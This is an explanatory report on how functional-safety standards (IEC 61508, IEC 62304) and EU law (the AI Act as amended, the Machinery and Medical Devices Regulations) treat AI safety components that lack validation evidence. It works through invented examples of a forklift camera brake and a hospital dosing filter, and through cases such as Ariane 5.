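# Using AI safety components before they are validated: assurance standards, minimal early releases and regulation

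## What assurance standards require and what "unvalidated" means

An AI safety component is an AI system that people install to prevent or limit harm, such as a camera model that stops a machine near a person. Industries where failures can kill already have procedures that require particular evidence before anyone relies on a safety component. Engineers wrote most of those procedures with relays, valves and conventional code in mind, and AI components often lack some of the required evidence. Whether anyone may use one before that evidence exists, and for what, depends partly on technical standards and partly on law.

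The central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. It covers functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. According to Lundteigen (2026), in the Norwegian university course text *Functional Safety*, process plants, machinery, nuclear power and cars have sector standards that build on IEC 61508, while aviation has a separate family of standards. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on part 1 of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

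Two invented examples illustrate the rules. A warehouse fits a forklift with a camera and a vision model that applies the brake when it detects a person in the forklift's path. The forklift still has its driver and its original brakes. The model can fail by missing someone, or by braking hard for a shadow and throwing the load. A hospital runs a chat assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines, and a separate language model checks each draft answer and is meant to block dangerous dosing advice. This filter can fail by letting a tenfold overdose through, or by blocking a correct answer in an emergency. Both the vision model and the filter are safety components in the ordinary sense (a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property), though each law that uses the term words its definition differently.

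### From hazard to approval

Work towards approval starts with analysts listing the ways the machine, in its surroundings, could harm people and estimating how likely and how severe each harm is. The gap between that risk and a tolerable one is the risk reduction that safety measures must provide, as HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains. In one common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts ask what would happen if each signal were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that AI may need extra prompts, such as an output that "is a lie". They also point out that remedies bring hazards of their own. If a fire-suppression system is added, for example, its possible failure must be analysed too, and the forklift's thrown load is likewise a hazard created by a remedy.

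The analysis produces a list of safety functions, and each must be specified in terms of what has to happen and how reliably. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. An equivalent for the forklift might be that the truck stops before it reaches any person in its path, in that warehouse's aisles and lighting, with a stated reliability.

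The reliability target takes the form of a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades. A demand is an occasion on which the safety function is needed. If demands come less than once a year on average, the relevant measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when someone needs it. For more frequent demands, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) and Lundteigen give the same bands from the 2010 edition:

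| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand. In IEC's example, adding a SIL 1 function with a factor of 80 reduces the frequency of a fatal accident from about once in 10 years to about once in 800 years.

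Neither invented component is low-demand, so the per-hour column applies to both. As a made-up example, suppose a person walks into the forklift's path 50 times a year and the driver fails to react one time in ten, which HSE gives as a typical assumption for a plant operator who has to act on demand. The camera brake then faces five demands a year, and a model that detects 99% of people would miss one about every 20 years. If the forklift runs 4,000 hours a year, that is 0.05 ÷ 4,000, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, slightly above the limit for the weakest band.

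Better detection would bring the number inside the band, but that alone would not be enough to achieve the level. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* ties these figures to random hardware failures, which come from parts degrading. Software fails instead because of systematic faults, which are mistakes in the specification, design or code that produce the same failure whenever the triggering conditions recur. According to IEC, the SIL concept exists because of systematic failures.

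For software, then, a SIL is largely a grade of development effort. Developers write safety requirements, an architecture, module designs and code, then test the modules, the assembled system and the whole. At every stage they check their output against that stage's inputs and keep records. The standard's recommendations for individual techniques also vary by level. In an example Lundteigen reproduces, static analysis, an automated search of the code for error-prone constructs, has no recommendation at SIL 1 or 2 but is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4, where a developer who skips it has to explain why. After these stages, the finished software is validated, and then the installed system.

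In many industries the developer combines all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. A safety case for the dosing filter might open with the claim that dangerous advice reaches a clinician no more than a stated number of times a year. Narrower claims about the range of medicines, the filter's miss rate and what happens when the filter crashes would support it, and each would rest on test results or analysis. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should build the argument from the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. People in the field call a case written afterwards to justify a decision already made "paper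 safety".

People from outside the project then assess the work. Lundteigen describes an assessment in which one or two people prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on interviews, and spot-check the main documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety requirements. They do not redo the tests. The process-industry standard requires one such assessment before start-up and more at intervals during operation. Approval is a separate decision by a regulator to let a product go on sale or a plant run. The regulator may rely heavily on the assessor's findings, but the assessor cannot grant approval.

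### Verification, validation, proof and approval

Four of these terms are easy to run together, and a component can have any one of them without the other three.

Verification means checking that a component meets its written specification. Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into three tasks: showing that the specification covers the requirements, that the implementation matches the specification, and that anything extra in the build, such as the unused part of a software library, has no unacceptable effect. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* gives a simple example of verification without validation, which involves no theorem or regulator. Company X sells a box and has checked that it performs its task. Company Y wants to use the box in a particular system. Until Y tries the box under that system's conditions, the box is verified but not validated.

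Validation means showing that a component does what its intended use requires, in the conditions of that use. Suppose the warehouse stages crossings in every aisle and on every shift, and the truck meets its safety requirement throughout, but the vendor never wrote a specification for the vision model. Lundteigen notes that the training data usually stand in for one. The warehouse then has good evidence that the brake suits its use, but no document to verify the model against. An assessor working to IEC 61508 would not accept this, because the standard requires evidence of both validation and verification.

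A mathematical proof of correctness shows that a design or program has a precisely stated property for every input its assumptions allow. Engineers call this formal verification and normally use it as one part of verification, but it can also be done alone. Someone might prove that the forklift's braking rule always stops the truck in time, given a correct distance reading and a dry floor. The proof would hold even if nobody had checked the code in the truck, but it would not cover wet floors.

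A regulator can approve a component before most of the evidence exists, for example by letting the hospital collect data by trying the filter on one ward under supervision. Approval after full certification can also rest on faulty requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX with MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, then grounded the fleet in 2019–2020 after two crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby list MCAS among "system failures", accidents that often arise from interactions between parts that meet their requirements, though the requirements may be faulty.

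In this report, "formal validation" means validation carried out and recorded in the way a standard requires. It does not imply a mathematical proof, as "formal verification" does.

IEC 61508 ties validation to a specific intended use, but a note to the definition explains software validation as confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification. If the forklift's specification mentions only people who are standing or walking, a model that ignores a worker kneeling by a pallet could pass. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* points out that engineers have no term for software that meets its specification but still acts wrongly in circumstances the specification left out. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases and in design and implementation in 15%. Checking software against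 its specification cannot catch faults in the specification, so there is good reason to prefer the broader sense of validation, which refers to the actual use and its conditions.

### Three kinds of missing evidence

A component is unvalidated if it lacks some or all of the validation evidence that the applicable standard requires. It may still work well. The term covers three situations that call for different responses.

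Sometimes a component is unvalidated because nobody gathered the evidence. The filter's vendor might have tried a few dozen questions, liked the results and shipped the product. Ordinary work could supply much of the missing evidence. Pharmacists could list the dose limits for the medicines the hospital uses, write test questions around them and count how many the filter misses. The obstacle is the time and money this takes. Older conventional software can also lack evidence when its development records are sparse, and several standards have special routes for accepting it.

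In other cases the evidence exists but was gathered for a different use. The camera vendor may have thorough records from outdoor yards in daylight, while the warehouse has dim aisles and pallets in reflective wrap. The IEC's vocabulary, which *Verification and Validation (V&V)* quotes, includes a note that different intended uses may call for multiple validations. Someone has to work out which results still apply and redo the other tests. This gap is probably the easiest to overlook, because the buyer receives a thick file of genuine evidence and perhaps a genuine certificate.

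The hardest case is when no accepted method exists for producing the evidence. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI at all, because of the properties it expects of safety software. The specification should be correct, but a trained model's specification is only implicit in its data. The software should be free of design faults, but reviewers cannot inspect a trained model's behaviour as they would inspect ordinary code. It should also be simple enough to understand and predictable on every demand, and a trained model may be neither. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar position from the theory of assurance. Very high confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which they consider currently infeasible for machine learning. They acknowledge that a rival approach, which seeks assurance in the model itself through careful training and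 examination, has merit when done well.

Even the accepted method for validating conventional software has critics. IEC 61508 makes testing the main method, a requirement that *Verification and Validation (V&V)* calls "astonishing" for ultra-reliable systems, citing the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. The standard's third edition will not settle how to validate AI. Its first part clarifies how AI falls within the scope, but IEC describes the related requirements as limited to hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. Separate AI-specific standards are intended to supply the methods.

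One component can have all of these gaps. The dosing filter might have no test results for children's doses, good results only from another hospital's adult wards, and no accepted argument that a language model will handle unfamiliar phrasings of a question as it handles familiar ones. The hospital's pharmacists could produce the children's results in a few weeks and also show how far the other hospital's results apply to their own. Under the 2010 edition, the gap on unfamiliar phrasing would remain.

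## When an AI tool counts as a safety component

The gaps in the dosing filter's evidence are an engineering problem under any legal category, but the filter's legal duties depend on its category. The broadest European Union (EU) law on AI is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, whose heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists risk management, control of training data, logging and human oversight among those duties. Most of them fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name.

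A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment and policing. It can also be high-risk under Article 6(1), either as a safety component of a regulated product or as a regulated product itself. The camera brake and the dosing filter raise questions mainly under Article 6(1).

### The amended definition

Under Article 3(14), a part of a product or AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both criteria and explained the first. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider sets that purpose in its instructions, sales material and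 technical documentation.

The camera brake passes both tests. Its vendor sells it to prevent injuries, and if it brakes hard in response to a shadow, the load may fall on someone.

The same amendments added three paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(1c) concerns third-party assessment of products, which is a separate condition for high-risk status.

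Together, Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) change little, since a system with no safety purpose and no dangerous failures was never a safety component. They may make a difference where only property is at risk, because the definition in Article 3(14) includes danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A routing optimiser that could damage stock without hurting anyone meets the failure test in the definition, but Article 6(1a) arguably excludes it and Article 6(1b) does not bring it back into scope.

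The new wording of Article 3(14) has applied since 27 July 2026, when the amending regulation entered into force, because the Act's chapter of definitions already applied. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the three new paragraphs, the same day the duties for Article 6(1) systems start. The new paragraphs could matter earlier for critical infrastructure, where safety components have their own category in Annex III. The Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027, and Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation" as a whole.

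### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed official reading of these tests. It quotes the old definition because the Commission issued it on 19 May 2026, twelve days after negotiators provisionally agreed the amendments but before Parliament and the Council adopted them. Its explanation of "safety function" is almost word for word the clause that the legislators later added, so most of its reasoning should also apply to the new definition.

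The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines as of early December 2026. Its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described the text as a draft in September, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Jones Day expects, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, that the national authorities that police the market will use them as a benchmark.

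The Commission divides safety functions into preventive and mitigating ones. Preventive functions include detecting a situation that may lead to injury, detecting wear in a safety-related part, and stopping a machine from starting when it behaves abnormally. Mitigating functions limit the harm once danger has arisen, for example by triggering a safe stop. The Commission gives the example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and slows or stops the robot to prevent injury. The camera brake does much the same job on a vehicle.

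The preventive list also includes supervising another system that performs a safety function. If the warehouse adds an AI program that checks whether the forklift's camera is delivering usable images, that program is also a safety component on the Commission's reading, even though it does not control the brake. This reading makes sense, because a program that wrongly reports that the camera is working can hide a dangerous fault. Adding an AI check to a safety component can therefore add another component that needs evidence.

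Three of the Commission's examples show how the failure test works:

- An AI system tunes the burner of a household gas appliance for efficiency. That is not a safety purpose, but if a malfunction could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion, the system is a safety component. One that merely schedules the heating around a family's habits is not.
- An AI system in a lift times the doors and detects obstacles. The provider may intend only efficient operation, but a malfunction could injure a passenger, so the system is a safety component.
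- A smart thermostat learns a household's routine. If its failure means only discomfort or a higher bill, it is not a safety component. If failure could endanger someone, or if the provider gives the thermostat a safety purpose, it is.

Whether an AI tool counts as a safety component depends as much on the design of the product as on the AI model. The burner optimiser in the gas example would not count in an appliance whose other parts made a dangerous mixture impossible. According to the Commission, the likelihood of failure "must not just be a theoretical possibility", and the relevant evidence is the system's architecture and failure modes. A provider therefore has to do some hazard analysis to find out whether the duties apply.

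### The product must need third-party assessment

A safety component is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act covers the product and requires it to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements. The manufacturer can do this alone for simple, low-risk products, but other products require an independent organisation to take part, usually a "notified body" that a national authority has designated.

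Some product laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way of meeting the law. Whether such a product "requires" third-party assessment is not obvious, but the Commission thinks it does for classification purposes. It argues that the legislature singled the product out for closer scrutiny, and that a manufacturer cannot change the risk class by choosing one procedure over another. It relies on a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) in the EU's toy safety law, which states that this choice should not affect classification. William Fry notes that some in industry had hoped for the opposite answer, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this broad reading covers more products than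 businesses may have assumed.

Under the amended Act, high-risk status alone does not oblige a manufacturer to hire a notified body if the product law lets the manufacturer choose whether to use one. But a manufacturer that assesses its own product must also have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 6(1c) excludes products from the high-risk category under Article 6(1) if they need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. For example, a connected thermostat with a frost alarm for a frail resident may well be a safety component, but it is not high-risk under that article if it needs outside assessment only because of its radio.

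### A tool with "advisory" on the label

Suppose the camera vendor disconnects the brake, so that the system only sounds a buzzer, and sells it as an "advisory driver aid". The vendor could cite Recital 7 of the amending regulation, which excludes systems that solely fulfil functions "related to user assistance" from the notion of a safety function. But Article 6(1a) is narrower and excludes only the non-safety-related aspects of user assistance. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and warning a driver about a person in the truck's path is plainly related to safety.

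The label does not change the camera's intended purpose if the vendor's brochure promises fewer collisions. In the general part of its draft, the European Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. The vendor could avoid the purpose test by consistently marketing the camera for something else, such as counting pallets, but the failure test would still apply.

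The driver's role does matter under the failure test. A false alarm from a buzzer cannot throw a load by itself, because the driver can look before braking. But a tool only has to meet one of the two tests, so one that exists to warn people of danger is still a safety component even if its failures are harmless.

### A failed monitor that leaves things as they were

The vendor might argue instead that the camera cannot endanger anyone by failing. If it fails, the warehouse still has a forklift with a driver and ordinary brakes, which was lawful before the camera was fitted. This argument does not change the classification of a tool sold as protection, because such a tool already qualifies under the purpose test. The argument matters for tools with no declared safety purpose, such as a fleet-management camera that also flags pedestrians and that drivers come to trust.

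The Commission's draft can be read either way on whether such tools count as safety components. It defines endangerment as "an increase in hazard", which suggests comparing the product with and without the tool. By that comparison, a silent failure adds no hazard. But the draft also counts false negatives and loss of function as failures, and one of its examples of endangerment is a system that causes a product to "remain in an unsafe state". A camera that misses a person while the truck keeps moving might fit that description.

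The draft does not specify a baseline for comparing risk. It should sensibly be based on how people behave once they have the tool. If drivers still look round every corner, a camera failure adds no risk. If they have stopped looking, the same failure is more dangerous than having no camera, so the tool should count as a safety component. The provider would need to observe drivers in real warehouses to know which is true.

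### The hospital filter

A filter can be a safety component in law without being high-risk. The dosing filter is a safety component under Article 3(14) because it is part of an AI system, the chat assistant, and exists to prevent harm to patients. Article 6(1), however, covers safety components of products under the Annex I laws, and a chat assistant does not become such a product just because a hospital uses it. Annex III does not obviously cover the filter either, because its category for safety components concerns infrastructure such as road traffic and water, gas and electricity supply.

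The Medical Devices Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, is one of the Annex I laws and the most likely way to close the gap. Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating disease. In *Snitem and Philips France* (case C-329/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that prescribing software was a medical device because it used a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it never acted on the body. The court was applying the directive that preceded the current regulation, but its reasoning probably still holds.

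A filter that compares a proposed dose with the patient's weight and kidney function closely resembles the software in that case. Under the current regulation, software that informs treatment decisions generally falls into a class that requires assessment by a notified body. Such a filter would then be high-risk, either as a medical device itself or as a safety component of an assistant that is a medical device. A filter that checks answers against a general table of dose limits, with no patient data, is closer to a reference book and may fall outside the regulation. Both filters could miss the same tenfold overdose, so it is hard to justify on grounds of risk that the filter without patient data would be subject to lighter duties under the AI Act.

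The hospital should also check whether it has become the provider. Under Article 25(1) of the Act, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. This could apply to a hospital that writes its own instructions for a commercial language model to make it a patient-specific dose checker. The hospital would then have no vendor to supply the missing evidence.

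### Machinery and "self-evolving behaviour"

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, also defines "safety component", but the Commission treats that definition as independent of the AI Act's, so only the AI Act's counts for high-risk classification. Under the Machinery Regulation, the component must be intended to fulfil a safety function, and its failure must endanger people. It must also be on the market separately from the machine, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place.

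The Machinery Regulation requires a component to meet all of these conditions, whereas the AI Act requires it to meet only one of its two tests. A camera brake sold as a kit for existing forklifts meets both laws' definitions. If the forklift's manufacturer builds in the same camera and never sells it separately, it is a safety component only under the AI Act. The same is true of an efficiency optimiser whose failure could injure someone, because the Machinery Regulation requires a safety purpose and the optimiser has none.

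Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that get closer scrutiny. Products in Part A always need third-party assessment. They include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. They also include machines with such systems built in, but only the built-in system then needs the assessment. For Part B products, manufacturers may assess conformity themselves if they apply suitable harmonised standards.

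The wording leaves room for dispute over the most common kind of model. The vendor of the camera brake trains a vision model and fixes its parameters before shipping it, so the model does not learn in the warehouse. On the narrow reading, its behaviour is therefore not "self-evolving". The regulation's safety requirements support this reading. Manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour over the machine's life, and a model with fixed parameters has no such evolution.

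On the broad reading, the phrase describes how the behaviour came about. The model learned from data how to recognise a person, rather than following rules someone wrote, and the words "using machine learning approaches" point to that process. This reading also fits the purpose of the category, because a frozen model is as hard for reviewers to inspect as one that keeps learning. The narrow reading would leave the category nearly empty, because few manufacturers would let a safety function change itself unsupervised on a customer's site.

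The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the broad one better fits the reasons for outside assessment. Neither is easy to apply when a vendor retrains its model every month and sends out the new version, because the forklift's behaviour changes even though the model does not change itself.

The dispute matters more for a camera built into an ordinary forklift than for one sold separately. Part B already lists protective devices that detect people, so a separately sold camera probably needs closer scrutiny even if its model is frozen. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, products in both parts meet the AI Act's third-party condition, so for that camera the dispute would decide only whether a notified body is compulsory. Ordinary forklifts are generally not on the list, so a built-in camera with a frozen model might face no third-party requirement and fall outside the high-risk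 category.

The amendments moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where few provisions apply directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Article 6(1) of the AI Act still determines which of those systems are high-risk. The amended list of provisions that apply to machinery includes Article 6(1) but not 6(1a) to 6(1c). A court would probably read the four paragraphs together, but the omission leaves some uncertainty for a manufacturer that relies on the exclusion for user assistance.

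### The dispute over narrowing the definition

The European Union legislators say in recital 7 that they changed the definition because the old wording was too unclear for providers to tell whether a system was a safety component, and could extend high-risk status further than the risks justified. They wanted to cover only systems that could harm people's health and safety or damage property. They add that a system does not have a safety function merely because it operates inside a regulated product.

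IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, warned that narrowing the term "safety component" risked "de facto deregulation" of systems that affect workers' safety. It made the warning in *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter sent to the European Parliament's lead negotiator on 6 May. Two days later, the European Trade Union Confederation similarly warned that AI in products used by workers could reach the market without high-risk status and so bypass the minimum safeguards. Its statement appears in the Estonian Trade Union Confederation's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). After the deal, industriAll Europe still listed the weakened definition among its complaints.

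Ståhl and Romani (2026) make the European confederation's case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* with their own forklift example. The forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage, and the driver stops the truck just in time. Afterwards nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They warn that any further narrowing of the high-risk category could exclude AI-supported braking.

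The unions had good reason to worry about one version of the text, a parliamentary negotiating draft from March published by Table.Briefings (2026). Under that draft, a system would perform a safety function only if its functioning was "necessary" for compliance with EU safety requirements. A forklift that already met those requirements would not need the added camera, so the camera brake would probably have failed the purpose test. The draft would have excluded many of the protections that companies add voluntarily.

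The adopted definition has no such condition. Emergency braking that exists to prevent collisions passes the purpose test, and Article 6(1b) expressly keeps the failure test for health and safety. The unions' fear looks overstated as a reading of Article 3(14). Their objection to the move of machinery is stronger, because the Machinery Regulation does not yet contain the replacement duties. Their objection is also stronger against the third-party condition, which can leave a built-in brake outside the high-risk category even when it is clearly a safety component.

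## How standards admit existing software without full development records

Both invented components contain software that someone else wrote for other purposes. The camera brake runs on a general-purpose operating system and an image-processing library, and the core of the dosing filter is a commercial language model. Whatever legal category these products fall into, their vendors cannot show requirements, designs and review records for parts they did not develop, and the suppliers of those parts may never have kept such records.

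Engineers dealt with missing development records long before machine learning, and several industries let developers replace them with other evidence, such as new tests, analysis of the code or a history of trouble-free use. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more evidence the developer generally needs. According to the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, IEC 61508 does not allow anyone to use a software element in a safety-related system if no evidence supports it.

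### The 2001 report on uncertain pedigree

In May 2001 HSE published a research report on "software of uncertain pedigree", or SOUP. According to Adelard's *Reports*, HSE had asked the consultancy how developers could use existing components and still comply with IEC 61508. The American nuclear industry already had guidance on accepting commercial parts by 1988, and aviation's software standard covered reused software by 1992. Adelard added a method that was not specific to one industry.

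*Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises the method. The developer compiles an "evidence profile" for each existing component from test results, analysis of the product and its development, and field experience. A hazard analysis then determines what would happen if the component failed. The developer either adds defences against those failures, such as a separate check on the component's output, or shows that the failures are rare enough not to need them. Black-box tests and field experience are enough for some uses, but analysis of the source code may be essential at the higher safety integrity levels (SILs).

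Their worked example, DUST-EXPERT, resembles the dosing filter. It is a program that advises factories on handling explosive dusts. Its target was SIL 2, which meant at most one dangerous answer in 100 consultations, and its developers aimed for one in 1,000. The developers relied on Microsoft Windows, a Microsoft C++ compiler and a commercial system for the programming language Prolog. The evidence for these products was mainly their large user base and the suppliers' track records.

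The developers therefore listed what each product could do wrong. If Windows failed, the user would see a crash or a freeze. A fault in the compiler or the Prolog system could produce a wrong answer that looked normal, so the developers checked the code with separate analysis tools and ran acceptance tests. They also ran enough statistical tests to support the one-in-1,000 figure, which the suppliers' reputations alone would not have supported.

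### Medical devices and IEC 62304

In IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, SOUP stands for "software of unknown provenance". The definition, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, covers generally available software not developed for use in the medical device, and previously developed software without adequate development records. A note from 2015 adds that a complete medical device software system cannot be SOUP. If the dosing filter is a medical device, its vendor can treat the language model inside it as SOUP, but not the filter as a whole.

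The duties depend on the software's safety class. Class A software cannot lead to unacceptable risk, class B can lead to a non-serious injury, and class C can lead to a serious injury or death. To choose the class, the manufacturer assumes the software will fail and then considers the protections outside it. A more accurate language model would therefore not lower the filter's class, but having a pharmacist independently check every dose might.

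In every class, the manufacturer records the name, supplier and exact version of each SOUP item and plans how to handle its updates. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must also:

- specify what the item has to do in the device, and how well;
- specify the hardware and other software that the item needs;
- test the item as part of the assembled software;
- review the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could endanger someone;
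- analyse how a failure of the item could contribute to harm, and control that risk.

Class C adds a duty to identify any separation between parts of the software that is needed to control risk. The SOUP duties increase sharply from class A to class B but very little from B to C, even though the possible harm rises from minor injury in class B to death in class C. The standard does not require a supplier audit for any class.

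The 2023 guidance on off-the-shelf software from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two documentation levels, as the Johner Institute explains. Both require a description of the software, a risk evaluation and testing. The higher level also requires assurance about the supplier's development methods and continued maintenance, which many suppliers cannot or will not give. In that case, the manufacturer can still try to justify using the software by showing that other measures control the risk.

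The current edition of IEC 62304 is still the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment, though its replacement is overdue. *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (Mannion, 2025) described a draft that would replace the three classes with two levels and in effect move class B software up to class C. Publication was then planned by August 2026. In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the draft had drawn almost 1,500 comments, that a second draft was coming, and that the new edition might not be published until 2029.

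### Three routes in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives a developer three ways to justify existing software in a safety function:

- **Route 1S, compliant development:** the original developers followed IEC 61508 at the required level.
- **Route 2S, proven in use:** a record of past operation stands in for the missing development evidence.
- **Route 3S, assessment of non-compliant development:** the developer assembles the evidence afterwards, for the new use.

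All three routes require a safety manual for the software. It identifies the version, lists outstanding faults, states the assumptions behind safe use and sets out the restrictions the buyer must observe. Even a certificate under Route 1S needs checking, because it may cover a different release or different hardware. Developers can also combine routes. In an example from the 61508 Association, a developer accepts an old release as proven in use because it has a good operating history, assesses the changes made since that release under Route 3S, and follows the standard in full from then on.

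For the proven-in-use route, the 2010 text on software refers to rules in the part on hardware, which excludes software from its scope. In 2016 IEC published a technical specification with rules written for software, but limited them to SIL 1 and 2. The developer must document every combination of inputs, execution order and timing that the new use will involve. Those combinations must have occurred with the same relative frequency in the earlier use, and the hardware and pattern of demands must be identical in both uses.

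The 61508 Association's guide is slightly looser on this last point, requiring only a "similar" operating profile, but it is strict about records. The developer needs auditable counts of the copies in use, a database of reported faults and a falling fault density. Bulk sales of untraceable licences do not count, because nobody can show that the customers ever ran the software. The developer must also compare the record with the failure figures for the SIL, which can require a very large number of operating hours.

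According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the third edition will bring the 2016 rules into the standard and add requirements for the two higher levels. Until it comes out, the 2010 edition and the 2016 specification apply.

### Ariane 5 and the limits of a good record

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's position and movement. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

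Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. The software tried to convert a value related to that speed into a 16-bit number, but the value was too large to fit, and the inertial reference unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

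The engineers had knowingly left that conversion unprotected because they reasoned that the value could not get so large, which was true of Ariane 4. Nobody had tested the system with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, and the unit's agreed specification did not include that trajectory. More successful Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed the problem, because none would have exposed the software to Ariane 5's speeds.

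The 2016 proven-in-use rules would have excluded this software because the new rocket gave it inputs that had not occurred in the old one. For the same reason, the camera vendor could not use its records from outdoor yards to justify the brake in the warehouse.

### Reconstructing the evidence

Route 3S is for software whose operating history is too short for a proven-in-use claim. Under the 61508 Association's guide, the developer reusing the software must write a full specification of what it must do in its new application, with the same rigour as for new software at the same safety integrity level. The developer also needs a sufficiently precise design description, tests and reviews of all parts of the code, and an analysis of every credible way the software could fail. The original developers need not have followed the standard, but the new developer must do most of the work it would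 have required of them.

One requirement is that the developer remove, disable or isolate any functions the new application does not need, or show by extensive testing that they cannot interfere. The calculation that brought down Ariane 5 was such a function. It helped to align the system before launch and had no purpose in Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers had left it running because Ariane 4 had needed it.

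The software company Codethink is trying this route with Linux, an operating system whose thousands of contributors never worked to a safety standard. The certification company exida (2025) assessed Codethink's version against the requirements for SIL 3. Embedded Computing Design's *Codethink Limited Announces Baseline Safety Assessment for Linux-Based OS* (2025) reported that the result supported Codethink's safety argument up to that level. This was a "baseline" assessment, and Codethink, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, says the full functional safety assessment is still under way. Even so, a large body of existing code that was not written to a safety standard can apparently get a long way through the process, and it helps that anyone can read the source code.

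### Cars, aircraft and nuclear plants

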